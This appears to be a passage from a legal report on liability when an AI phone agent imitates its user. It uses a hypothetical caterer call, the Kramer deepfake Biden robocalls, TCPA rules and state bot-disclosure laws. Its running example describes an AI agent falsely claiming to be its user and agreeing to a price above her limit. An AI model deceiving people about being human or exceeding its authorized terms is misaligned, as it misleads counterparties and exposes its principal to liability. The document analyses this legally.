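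Section 2.06 of the Restatement contains a version of this rule. An undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the legal agent's power below what a counterparty would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been disclosed. For Ana's call, the test is what Ben would have assumed about an assistant who called on Ana's behalf to hire a caterer. If $2,600 is an ordinary price for the job, he would have assumed that the assistant could agree to it, and the secret limit would not protect her. If the AI agent had agreed to $9,000 for a lunch for ten, he should have wondered whether an assistant could agree to that price.

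The rule fits only by analogy, because it assumes a human go-between and a hidden buyer. Watteau did not know the brewery existed, whereas Ben knows who is buying and is mistaken only about who is speaking. This makes Ben a more sympathetic claimant than Watteau.

The impersonation could also keep Ben from noticing a warning sign. Suppose the AI agent had said early in the call that it could not go above $2,000 and then agreed to $2,600. It would sound to Ben as if Ana had changed her mind. If he had known he was dealing with an agent, he would have had good reason to check with her before going ahead.

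An older rule, § 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), offers a compromise. It sometimes let a counterparty enforce the deal the principal had authorized when the agent's deal differed from it only in amount. If a court counted price as an amount, and Ben promptly agreed to do the job for $2,000, he could hold Ana to that figure.

### Can Ben cancel because of the false "yes"?

A person can usually cancel a contract if the other side's false statement led them into it. The statement must be either fraudulent or important enough to sway a reasonable person, and the listener must have been justified in believing it. Fraud by Ana would be hard to prove because she did not tell the AI agent to lie, but an innocent false statement is enough if it was important.

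Ana would probably be liable for the statement. Under § 6.11 of the Restatement, a legal agent's false statement in making a contract is treated as the statement of an undisclosed principal if the legal agent had authority to make true statements on the same subject. Anyone Ana sent to hire a caterer would have had authority to tell Ben truthfully who was calling, so by analogy the false answer is treated as hers.

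It is less clear whether the answer was important enough. Ben wanted a customer who would pay, and he got Ana's card. But he asked the question, and businesses hung up on Meta's test calls once they realized they were talking to an AI. He could also testify that he would have asked the real Ana to confirm the price.

Section 6.11 has a separate rule for a legal agent who falsely denies acting for anyone. The counterparty may cancel if the legal agent or the principal had notice that the counterparty would not have dealt with that principal. For example, a landowner who refuses to sell to a rival could cancel a sale to a buyer who hid that he was working for the rival. The rule doesn't help Ben, because he was happy to deal with Ana.

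Cancelling would do Ben little good, however, because he would have to return the $500 deposit and would be left with $700 worth of food. It makes sense only if he gets a better booking before he buys the food. After that, he would do better to enforce the contract or claim his losses from the false statement. He has to choose fairly quickly after learning the truth, since a person who carries on with a deal loses the right to cancel it. Ana cannot cancel on the ground that her own AI agent lied, because the right to cancel belongs to the person who was misled.

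### What Ben can recover

If the $2,600 deal binds Ana, Ben is entitled to the position he would have been in had she kept to it. He starts with the price, subtracts the $800 he no longer has to spend and subtracts the deposit he already holds:

$2,600 − $800 − $500 = $1,300

With the $500 deposit, that gives him $1,800, which covers the $700 he spent on food and the $1,100 profit he expected. If a court awards only his reliance loss, Ana owes him $200, which is the $700 minus the deposit. A judge who relied on estoppel might award only the $200, because § 2.05 makes a person "subject to liability" without fixing the amount.

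| Outcome | Further payment | Where Ben ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The $2,600 deal binds Ana | Ana pays $1,300 | $1,100 profit |
| The deal binds her at $2,000 | Ana pays $700 | $500 profit |
| Ana owes reliance loss only | Ana pays $200 | Breaks even |
| Ana owes nothing and Ben keeps the deposit | None | $200 loss |
| Ana owes nothing and Ben returns the deposit | Ben pays $500 | $700 loss |

Even if there is no contract, Ben may not have to repay the whole deposit. The law of restitution, which covers the return of money paid without a good reason, protects a recipient who spent the money in good faith before learning of the problem. Ben bought food for Ana's party after the charge to her card went through, so he has a fair argument for keeping the $500.

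These figures also assume that Ben did what he could to limit his losses. If he had sold $300 of the food to another customer, or found a smaller job for the date, Ana would owe correspondingly less.

The choice of legal theory therefore changes Ben's award by $1,100, the difference between the full award and his reliance loss. The full award is easier to justify if Ana chose a product that concealed that it was an AI when services that disclose this were available. The smaller award is more attractive if she reasonably believed that her limit would hold, since it repays what Ben spent without making her pay his profit on a party at a price she had refused.

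### A warranty that nobody gives

Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to make a contract for someone else without the power to do so implicitly promises that they have it. This warranty of authority lets the counterparty sue a human go-between who oversteps.

Suppose a human assistant, Carla, tells Ben that she is calling for Ana and agrees to $2,600, and a court finds that the deal does not bind Ana. Carla owes Ben what he would have gained from Ana's performance, which is the same $1,300. She owes it even if she honestly believed she had authority to agree to the price. She avoids liability only if she told Ben she wasn't guaranteeing her authority, if he knew she lacked it, or if Ana ratifies the deal.

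Software cannot give this warranty because § 6.10 applies to persons. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to work under the principal's control. In its discussion of loyalty, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that an AI agent "can owe nothing" and that the duty has to move to someone else, such as the deployer.

The obvious candidates to take over the warranty are Ana and the provider. The provider can pay, but it supplied a voice and a phone line and never claimed to be making a contract for Ana. If Ana gave the warranty, she would owe Ben the same $1,300 as under the contract, so the warranty would add nothing to holding her to the deal.

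The false "yes" creates a further gap. The warranty is triggered when a caller claims to be calling for someone else, as Carla did, but Ana's AI agent claimed to be Ana. Ben could sue a human mimic for fraud, but here there is no mimic to sue.

This strengthens the case for treating the AI agent as Ana's tool. If a court released her from the deal, Ben could only claim his reliance loss or try to recover from the provider, with whom he has no contract.

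### Transcripts and wiretap claims

A call like Ana's leaves a record. REALLY's article on VentureBeat describes a transcript that is sent to the subscriber, and other calling services keep one too. In California, the record can lead to a lawsuit even if nothing went wrong with the deal.

Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe three recent suits. One is *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a woman who called a Chipotle says that SoundHound's AI agent answered, transcribed the call as it happened, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but complains that it did not reveal that another company was listening and would use the call for itself.

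Thompson is suing under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 of the Act prohibits intercepting messages in transit, § 632 prohibits recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, and § 632.7 does the same for certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. If Ben were in California, § 632.7 would be the natural choice, because he answered on his mobile. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that § 632.7 covers the parties to a call as well as eavesdroppers. Ana would argue that a live transcript is not a recording. An injured person can claim $5,000 for each violation, nearly four times the most Ben could recover on the catering contract.

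Consent is the usual defence, but it is hard to see how Ben could have consented. OpenCall's opening notice mentions the transcription, but a caller that claims to be Ana gives Ben no reason to think software is transcribing his words.

Thompson argues that SoundHound was a third party on the line rather than the restaurant's tool, and she cites its privacy policy, which describes using conversations to improve the company's services. REALLY has an answer to that kind of claim, because it says that data leaving the phone is encrypted and processed without being exposed to the company. If that is right, REALLY looks more like the maker of a tape recorder, and the subscriber looks like the person who pressed record. The design that protects the subscriber's privacy may therefore make the subscriber an easier defendant than REALLY.

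*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns software that takes notes on video meetings without appearing as a participant. The federal Wiretap Act normally allows a recording if one party consents, so a Granola customer's own consent would normally be enough. The complaint invokes an exception for recordings made in order to commit a crime or tort, and relies on the alleged breaches of California law to meet it. The same argument against Ana would be weak, since she wanted a caterer and had no unlawful purpose.

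In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint in *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Google's use of Gemini to analyze Gmail, Chat and Meet, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed or explained how they had been harmed. They have since amended the complaint. Ben could point to a particular conversation, but his $700 loss came from the deal, not the transcript. Bleicher and Landis think Thompson probably left out a federal claim to stay in state court, where the rules on proving harm can be less strict, and Ben could do the same.

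## The fake Biden calls and the US federal robocall rules

Ben's claims so far depend on the deal Ana refused or on the transcript of the call. Federal law may give him another claim that depends only on the voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", even if the voice fools nobody and the caller keeps every promise. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Eighteen days earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

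### From a $150 recording to 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls, in which a fake Biden told Democrats to save their vote for November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On Saturday, January 20, 2024, three days before the primary, he sent the script to an acquaintance who worked as a magician in New Orleans. The magician made the recording the same day with software from ElevenLabs, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

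Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. It belonged to the household of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a Biden write-in campaign. Kramer wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one. Neither the former chair nor the chair's spouse knew about it.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays clients' recordings to lists of phone numbers, to place the calls. The company used the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation, and placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. Lingo Telecom, a Texas phone company, put 3,978 of them onto the network, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024) on Lingo's settlement.

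Lingo also vouched for the number by giving the calls an A under STIR/SHAKEN, the system US phone companies use to sign calls. The grade reflects what the company knows about the caller. A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, B means it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and C means it has no relationship with the caller. Lingo relied on Life's written assurance about its clients' numbers, its own past checks of Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns. It took no further step to find out whether Life's client could use this number.

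### Penalties, a trial and a civil suit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call, for the false number rather than the cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans misleading caller information sent with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The law firm Covington (2024) noted that the FCC did not allege that Kramer or Lingo had broken the robocall restrictions in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A month earlier, Lingo had settled for incorrectly giving the calls an A-level caller ID attestation. It agreed to a compliance plan and a $1 million payment, half of what the FCC had proposed.

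New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted ordering the calls, testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, and argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

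The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the calls sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The claims against Lingo ended by agreement in March 2025. In May, Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which required no damages from them. They acknowledged that the calls could have intimidated voters. They promised to have an employee listen to each recorded message before it went out and to make clients sign for every caller ID number they displayed.

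Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. His acquittal did not protect him, because the voters sued under different statutes and only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. In November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

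| Who | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Ordered the calls, wrote the script, chose the false number | $6 million FCC fine and $22,500 to three voters, both unpaid in December 2025; acquittal at the criminal trial |
| New Orleans magician | Made the recording | $150 fee; not a defendant in the civil suit |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | Not a defendant in the civil suit |
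| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | Compliance duties, no damages |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried 3,978 of the calls | $1 million penalty and a compliance plan |

Most of the liability fell on Kramer, who ordered the voice but dialled nobody. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge reasoned that a person initiates a call by taking the steps that physically place it, but can also be liable for calls that their legal agents place. Kramer was therefore liable for what Voice Broadcasting and Life did. The same reasoning could make Ana liable for the call to Ben even if a court decided that the provider had placed it, as long as the provider was acting as her legal agent.

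REALLY would fill several roles in this chain, since it clones the voice, places the call and sells the phone service. It could point only to its subscriber, while each of the companies in New Hampshire could point to a client or supplier who had told it something false.

All three voters realized that the caller was not Biden, and all voted. They still recovered money because the Act sets a fixed sum for each unlawful call. The court awarded each voter $500 under the Act and $2,000 under New Hampshire's election laws, then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. If someone had claimed the federal sum for all 9,581 calls, Kramer would have owed about $4.8 million, or $14.4 million after tripling.

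The judgment is weak evidence of how a court would treat Ana. Nobody argued Kramer's side, and his message was a recording, so it counted as "prerecorded" whether or not an AI voice is "artificial".

### What the Act requires on each kind of line

The Act does not define "artificial". On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that the word covers current AI technologies that generate human voices, and it refused to make an exception for software presented as equivalent to a live agent. The ruling allows AI calls, but callers who use such voices need the same consent as callers who play recordings.

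How much consent they need depends on the line they call. The rules are in 47 U.S.C. § 227(b) and the FCC regulations under it:

| Line | Consent to an artificial or prerecorded voice | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | Required for any call; in writing for telemarketing | Emergencies; calls the FCC has exempted, such as package-delivery notices, if the recipient pays nothing |
| Home landline | Required; in writing for telemarketing | Emergencies; non-commercial calls and commercial calls without advertising, up to three in 30 days |
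| Emergency lines, hospital and care-home rooms | Required | Emergencies |
| Ordinary business landline | Not required | None needed |

Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for the money they lost or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the caller acted wilfully or knowingly, the judge may award up to three times that amount.

The exemption for home landlines looks wide enough to cover a political message like Kramer's. The magistrate judge did not discuss it when recommending judgment, and Kramer was not there to raise it. But a call that hid who was behind it would have trouble meeting the FCC's conditions for the exemption, which include identifying the caller.

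### Ana's call to Ben's mobile

Ben answered on a mobile, so the strictest rule applies. The ban covers any number assigned to a mobile service, including one used for work, and it applies even to a single call like the one Ana's AI agent made. The Act also restricts automatic dialling systems, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), but a call that uses an artificial voice is covered even without such a system.

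Even if the AI agent had introduced itself as software and Ana had paid in full, she would still have needed Ben's consent to the call. Consent is also needed when Google's assistant phones a restaurant owner's mobile, even if it clearly says it is software.

Ana would not need Ben's written consent, because that requirement applies to telemarketing and she was trying to buy something. Her best defence is that Ben, a caterer, invited calls from customers by putting his mobile number on his website. In 1992 the FCC took the view that people who knowingly give out a phone number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise.

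Ben could answer that the Act requires "express" consent, and that posting his number on a website is not express consent to calls in a synthetic voice. How he gave out the number would probably matter. Ana would have a good defence if he had handed her his card at a wedding and told her to call, but a poor one if her AI agent had found the number in a directory that copied it without asking him.

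Without consent, Ben is owed at least $500. He could collect it on top of the $1,300 he would receive if the catering contract bound Ana, since the Act does not require him to have lost anything. If the contract did not bind her, his actual loss might exceed the fixed sum:

- If Ben keeps the $500 deposit, he has lost $200 on the food. The fixed $500 is greater, and tripling would raise it to $1,500.
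- If he has to return the deposit, he has lost $700. He could claim that instead, and tripling would raise it to $2,100.

Ana would object to the $700 figure, arguing that her refusal caused the loss, not the artificial voice. Ben would reply that he would have confirmed the price if he had known he was talking to an AI. Ana also faces a real risk of tripled damages. Some courts ask whether the caller knew the call broke the law, while others ask only whether the caller knew the facts that made it unlawful. Ana knew her AI agent would phone people in an artificial voice.

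The caller ID statute behind Kramer's $6 million fine would not apply to Ana, because a service like Clone calls from the subscriber's real number. Her phone company could properly give the call an A. That grade covers only the number, not the voice, but Ben's phone might mark the call as verified, which would help him show that he reasonably thought Ana was speaking.

### The same call to a landline

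Suppose that Ben had advertised the landline in his catering kitchen instead, and everything else about the call were the same. He would have no claim under section 227(b), because it does not require consent for artificial-voice calls to ordinary business landlines. If the landline were in his home, he would probably still have no claim, since Ana's call contained no advertising. State robocall laws might help him.

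He could have a claim if he paid for incoming calls, because the mobile rule also covers any service that charges the called party for the call. A toll-free number or a metered internet line might fall within it.

Whatever type of phone line is called, FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call. The false "yes" came close to satisfying this rule, because Ana was responsible for the call and Ben heard her name. The rule does not require the caller to say that the voice is artificial. Most courts have also held that private individuals cannot sue under the part of the Act that authorizes the rule.

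Ana could not have known which rules applied when she asked for a caterer. American mobile and landline numbers look alike, and people can move a number from one service to the other. A provider can check the line type in a commercial database before its software dials. That is a good reason to make the provider pay for a mistake, even where the law treats the user as the caller.

### The proposal to make AI callers say so

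In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose this clearly at the start of each call, in addition to identifying themselves. Under the text in the Federal Register, a business asking people to accept artificial-voice calls would also have to tell them that these might include AI-generated calls.

The FCC defined an AI-generated call broadly, as an outbound call made with a tool that generates an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text. The tool must use computational technology such as machine learning "to process natural language and produce voice or text content". Ana's call to Ben would qualify.

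Incoming calls fall outside the definition because the Act covers only calls that someone makes or initiates. If Ben had called Ana back to check the price and Clone had answered in her voice, the proposed rule would not have required any disclosure, so Ben would have lost its protection by trying to verify the deal.

The FCC also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice on phone calls. They would not need the other person's consent or have to follow the identification rules, as long as the call contained no advertising, and they would not have to prove their disability. Without an exemption, the Act, read literally, requires a woman who speaks through a synthesizer to get consent before calling a friend's mobile.

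The FCC described the exempt calls as ones in which the disabled person is "present and communicating". The exemption plainly covers a disabled man who types each reply for a synthetic voice to read out. It may not apply if he sends an AI agent to negotiate with a caterer while he does something else, although the errand is the same and he may need the help more than Ana does.

Consumer groups wanted stricter consent rules for cloned voices than for other artificial ones. The FCC asked whether callers should need separate consent for AI-generated calls, but it was concerned about businesses that already have consent for recorded messages. If that consent also covers AI-generated calls, a bank could have a fluent AI agent call a customer who agreed years ago to recorded balance alerts. Otherwise, the bank has to ask all its customers for consent again.

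In January 2025, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia made it harder for the FCC to require stricter consent. In *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, it struck down a rule that would have required consumers to consent to each seller separately. The court held that the FCC cannot narrow the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent", and a special form of consent for voice clones would face the same objection. The disclosure duty is easier to defend in court because the FCC based it partly on its power to set standards for systems that transmit artificial-voice messages.

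The comment period ended in October 2024, shortly before Donald Trump won the presidential election. More than two years after proposing the duty, the FCC has not adopted it. Insurance Journal reported that the agency had shown signs of moving toward looser regulation.

### Courts can now disagree with the FCC

For years, many federal judges thought they had to accept the FCC's reading of the Act. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to review FCC orders, and parties have 60 days to seek review. Trial judges applied any order that nobody had successfully challenged this way.

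The Supreme Court rejected this practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. While McLaughlin's suit over unwanted advertising faxes was under way, the FCC decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through online services, and the trial judge felt bound by that decision. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a judge in a damages suit must interpret the Act independently, giving the agency's view appropriate respect without being bound by it.

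Trial judges soon began to disagree. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois decided in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services* that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the Act's do-not-call provisions, while one in Oregon decided in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial* that they are. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that consent to recorded telemarketing calls need not be in writing, despite the FCC's rule, because the Act doesn't require that.

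These rulings did not involve AI agents that hold conversations, and the New Hampshire judgment involved a recording. Ana could ask a court to reject the FCC's view that her AI agent's voice is artificial. She could argue that Congress was concerned in 1991 with machines that talk over people and cannot answer them, while her agent listened to Ben and replied. She could add that the FCC's reading would make a call placed with a disabled person's speech synthesizer a robocall, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

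The wording of the Act favours Ben. A voice that software produces is artificial in the ordinary sense, and since the Act lists "prerecorded" separately, "artificial" must cover something other than recordings. The rule for mobiles also lacks the phrase "to deliver a message", which appears in the rule for home landlines and might suggest a one-way announcement. The FCC has ruled that the ban covers soundboard calls, even though a human operator is there to answer people by playing recorded clips. Ana's call had no human on her side, so Ben would probably win this point even before a judge who gave the FCC's view no special weight.

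*McLaughlin* could also weaken Ana's consent defence, which relies on the FCC's 1992 view that giving out a number amounts to permission. A judge may now reject that view too.

### Political calls without consent

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let any caller use artificial voices in non-commercial political calls to mobiles without prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the proposed conditions, which match the existing ones for home landlines: no more than three calls from one caller in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and each caller's own do-not-call list.

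Club for Growth wanted to use AI calls, including in more languages, before the November midterm elections, and said the current rules chill political speech. It noted that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobile phones about package deliveries. It also said the exemption it sought would make polling more accurate by letting groups reach more voters, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

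Rouzer of the National Consumer Law Center objected in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that the limit applies to each caller and that there are many political groups. Ten groups could make thirty calls to the same voter in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election. Rouzer added that AI agents, unlike fixed recordings, can get facts wrong and tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

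Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that the change could weaken a major deterrent. Other laws would still prohibit some deceptive calls. Even with the proposed exemption, Kramer's false number would have been illegal, and he would still have broken New Hampshire's election laws. But a voter who received an AI call on a mobile phone from a group that met the exemption's conditions would lose the $500 claim, the only penalty that does not require proof of deception.

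On September 4, the FCC asked for comment on the petition. Its notice, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), pointed out that the group needed an exemption under the Act as well as a waiver, because a waiver covers only the FCC's own regulations and the consent requirement is also in the Act. Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, urged the agency to refuse, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*. Swenson had reported that a ruling could come in late October. The petition was still pending on October 20, and no decision has been reported since the election on November 3.

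Even if the FCC grants the petition, it would not help Ana, because her call to hire a caterer is not political. But the FCC could use the same power to exempt calls like hers. The Act lets it exempt calls to mobiles if the recipient is not charged, and a 2019 amendment requires each exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often. An exemption could allow individuals' AI agents to phone businesses that advertise their numbers, with a limit on repeat calls. A court would find such an exemption harder to set aside than the 1992 view of consent, because Congress authorized the FCC to make exemptions. The FCC could also require the AI agent to identify itself as software at the start of the call. Ben would lose his $500 claim under the exemption, but he would get the warning he needed.

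## US state bot-disclosure laws applied to one phone call

Several states have passed disclosure rules like the one the FCC only proposed. Most are written for cases where a business runs the software and a consumer is on the other end. But in Ana's call, the consumer has the AI agent, and it misleads a business.

Suppose, in a more typical call, a window company's AI agent phones Luis at home. It sounds human, never mentions that it is software, and sells him $4,000 worth of windows. Luis had agreed in writing to such calls, so the company has met the federal consent rule.

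### Four statutes

California has two relevant laws. The bot law dates from 2018, when legislators were worried about automated accounts that pass for people to sell things or sway votes. Its main prohibition is in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. An older law governs automatic dialing-announcing devices, which dial numbers and play a message. Since January 2025, under AB 2905, callers who use these devices must also say if the recording has an artificial voice, according to Public.law's *Public Utilities Code section 2874*.

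Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. The current text is in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Maine's rule, set out in the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), took effect in September 2025.

| | California bot law | California dialing-device law | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anyone who uses a bot | Anyone who operates such a device, with some exemptions | "Suppliers" to consumers; licensed professionals | Anyone in trade and commerce with a consumer |
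| Channel | Online | Phone | Text, audio or video | Text or speech |
| Trigger | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity, in order to deceive about content and bring about a sale or sway a vote | A call that plays a prerecorded message | A clear question about whether the speaker is AI; for professionals, a high-risk interaction | A reasonable consumer might think the software is human |
| When and how | Clear and conspicuous, at no set time | A live human voice, before the recording plays | In answer to the question; for professionals, aloud at the start of a spoken interaction | Clear and conspicuous, at no set time |
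| Enforcer | None named; prosecutors can use the Unfair Competition Law | Public Utilities Commission | Division of Consumer Protection | Attorney General; buyers who lose money |
| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $500 per violation, disconnection of the device, or both | Up to $2,500 per violation; up to $5,000 for disobeying an order | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation; damages and legal fees in private suits |
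| Covers the call to Luis? | Probably not | Only if it plays a recording | Only if Luis asks | Yes |
| Covers Ana's call? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Almost certainly not |

### The window company's call to Luis

Maine's law protects Luis best. Its definition of a chatbot includes software that converses aloud, and the company must tell him that he is not dealing with a human. If he lost money, he could sue under the state's consumer protection statute, the Maine Legislature's *Unfair Trade Practices*, provided he sent a written demand 30 days beforehand. If the court finds a violation, it must award him reasonable legal fees. The rule doesn't specify when the company must tell him, but telling him after he had agreed to buy would be too late to prevent his mistake.

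In Utah the company doesn't have to disclose that the voice is AI until Luis makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether he is talking to a human or to AI. "Are you a robot?" would be enough. This rule is weak because people rarely ask about a voice they don't suspect. Utah does give companies a reason to disclose without being asked, because the state will not take enforcement action over a missed disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout. A company also can't avoid liability under the consumer laws that the division enforces by arguing that generative AI made the false statement.

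California's laws leave a gap for ordinary phone calls. The state's bot law applies only to someone who uses a bot "online". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) gives the definition of "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, and an ordinary phone call doesn't appear on any of these.

The dialing-device law covers phone calls but was written for recordings. Its required announcement must ask whether the person consents to hear "the prerecorded message", so the law is narrower than Mondaq's *AI Telemarketing Calls* suggests in summarizing it as a rule for businesses that use AI in calls. An early version of AB 2905 would have closed this gap. It expanded the definition of a device to include equipment that calls with an artificial voice, according to the California Assembly Committee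 on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 2905 (Low)* (2024). The final version amended only the announcement. A synthetic voice that reads a fixed sales pitch therefore needs a human introduction, while an AI agent that answers Luis's questions arguably does not, even though it is more likely to fool him.

An older provision might still apply to the company. Justia's *2005 California Public Utilities Code Sections 2871-2876* (2005) includes § 2875.5, which bars operators of automatic equipment that stores phone numbers from connecting a call when no person is available to act as an "agent or telemarketer". This fits diallers that call more people than the sales staff can talk to. Read literally, the section would also prohibit an AI sales call with no human standing by, even if the AI identified itself.

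Starting in January 2027, California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, will bar businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing that a customer service chatbot is human. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), they must also disclose any chatbot that is likely to mislead a reasonable person, using the same medium as the chatbot, so the notice on a phone call has to be spoken. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue. The law covers service to prospective customers, but it uses a customer's account address to determine where they live, and Luis would not have an account address before he bought anything. A regional window company would also probably fall below the revenue threshold.

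### Ana's call to Ben

Maine's rule applies to any "person", which on its face includes Ana. But that person must be engaging in trade and commerce "with a consumer", and Ben was the seller. Maine's highest court held in *Binette v. Dyer Library Association* (1996) that a transaction counts as trade or commerce only if it occurs in a business context, and Ana was planning a party. The bill's supporters also saw it as a duty on companies, judging by the Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*.

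Utah's original law would have favored Ben more than the current one. According to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill*, the 2024 law put the duty on a person who "uses, prompts, or otherwise causes" generative AI to interact with someone, in activities that the consumer protection division regulates. Ana prompted her AI agent to call Ben. The 2025 amendment replaced that wording with "a supplier". Utah Code's *13-11-3 Definitions* defines a supplier as a seller, lessor, broker or "other person who regularly solicits, engages in, or enforces consumer transactions". Ana buys things regularly, so she literally engages in consumer transactions. But the definition adds "whether or not he deals directly with the consumer", which makes sense only if the supplier is someone other than the consumer, and in the catering deal the supplier is Ben.

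A provider such as REALLY is a better target. It regularly sells phone service to consumers, so it is a supplier, and Ana's purchase of catering for her party is a consumer transaction. Under Utah's law, a supplier owes the duty to "an individual", who need not be the buyer, so the state could argue that REALLY used generative AI to talk to Ben in connection with Ana's purchase. REALLY would reply that Ana, not REALLY, used the software. It could also point out that the law covers only systems designed to simulate conversation "with a consumer", and Ben was not one.

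Even if the state won that argument, Ben's question would not have triggered Utah's disclosure rule, which requires a clear request to know whether the speaker is human. By saying "Is that Ana?", he asked only which person was speaking. If he had asked, "Am I talking to a real human?", a false yes would have been a violation.

California's bot law applies to buyers and sellers, whether individuals or companies, and covers deception meant to encourage "a purchase or sale". The word "online" is again a problem for Ben. He could argue that Ana's AI agent runs in a digital application, but he encountered it on his phone line. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a bot as an automated online account where substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, which sounds like a social media profile.

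If the AI agent had messaged Ben through Instagram, the "online" requirement would be met, but the intent requirement would be an obstacle. Ana must have intended to mislead Ben about the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive him about the content of the message. She didn't tell the agent to lie, and most of what it told him was true, including that a real customer wanted a caterer.

As in Luis's case, the dialing-device law does not apply because Ana's AI agent had no recording to play. If the law did apply, Ana would have had to come on the line herself, introduce the call and ask Ben's permission to continue, which would have largely defeated the purpose of having an agent hire him.

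Pennsylvania has come closest to protecting someone in Ben's position. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026) describes amendments, in force since October 19, 2026, that ban synthetic or computer-generated messaging used to defraud, deceive or mislead a "residential, business, or wireless subscriber". Ben is covered as a wireless subscriber, whether or not he is a consumer. But the ban is part of a telemarketing statute, so Ana could argue that it doesn't apply to someone who calls to buy. If it did apply, the state could seek up to $1,000. Ben himself probably couldn't sue, because Pennsylvania's consumer protection law allows suits only by people who bought for personal or household use.

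### The general duty that California dropped

A California bill, AB 410, would have covered Ana's call. It would have required anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person to make sure the bot identified itself when it first made contact, answered truthfully if asked whether it was a bot, and did not try to mislead anyone about being one. The bill would have expanded the definition of a bot from an online account to an "account or application" that a reasonable person could believe is human. It would also have removed the need to prove intent to deceive. Each violation could have cost Ana $1,000.

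The California Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill expired at the end of the two-year legislative session, which closed on August 31, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

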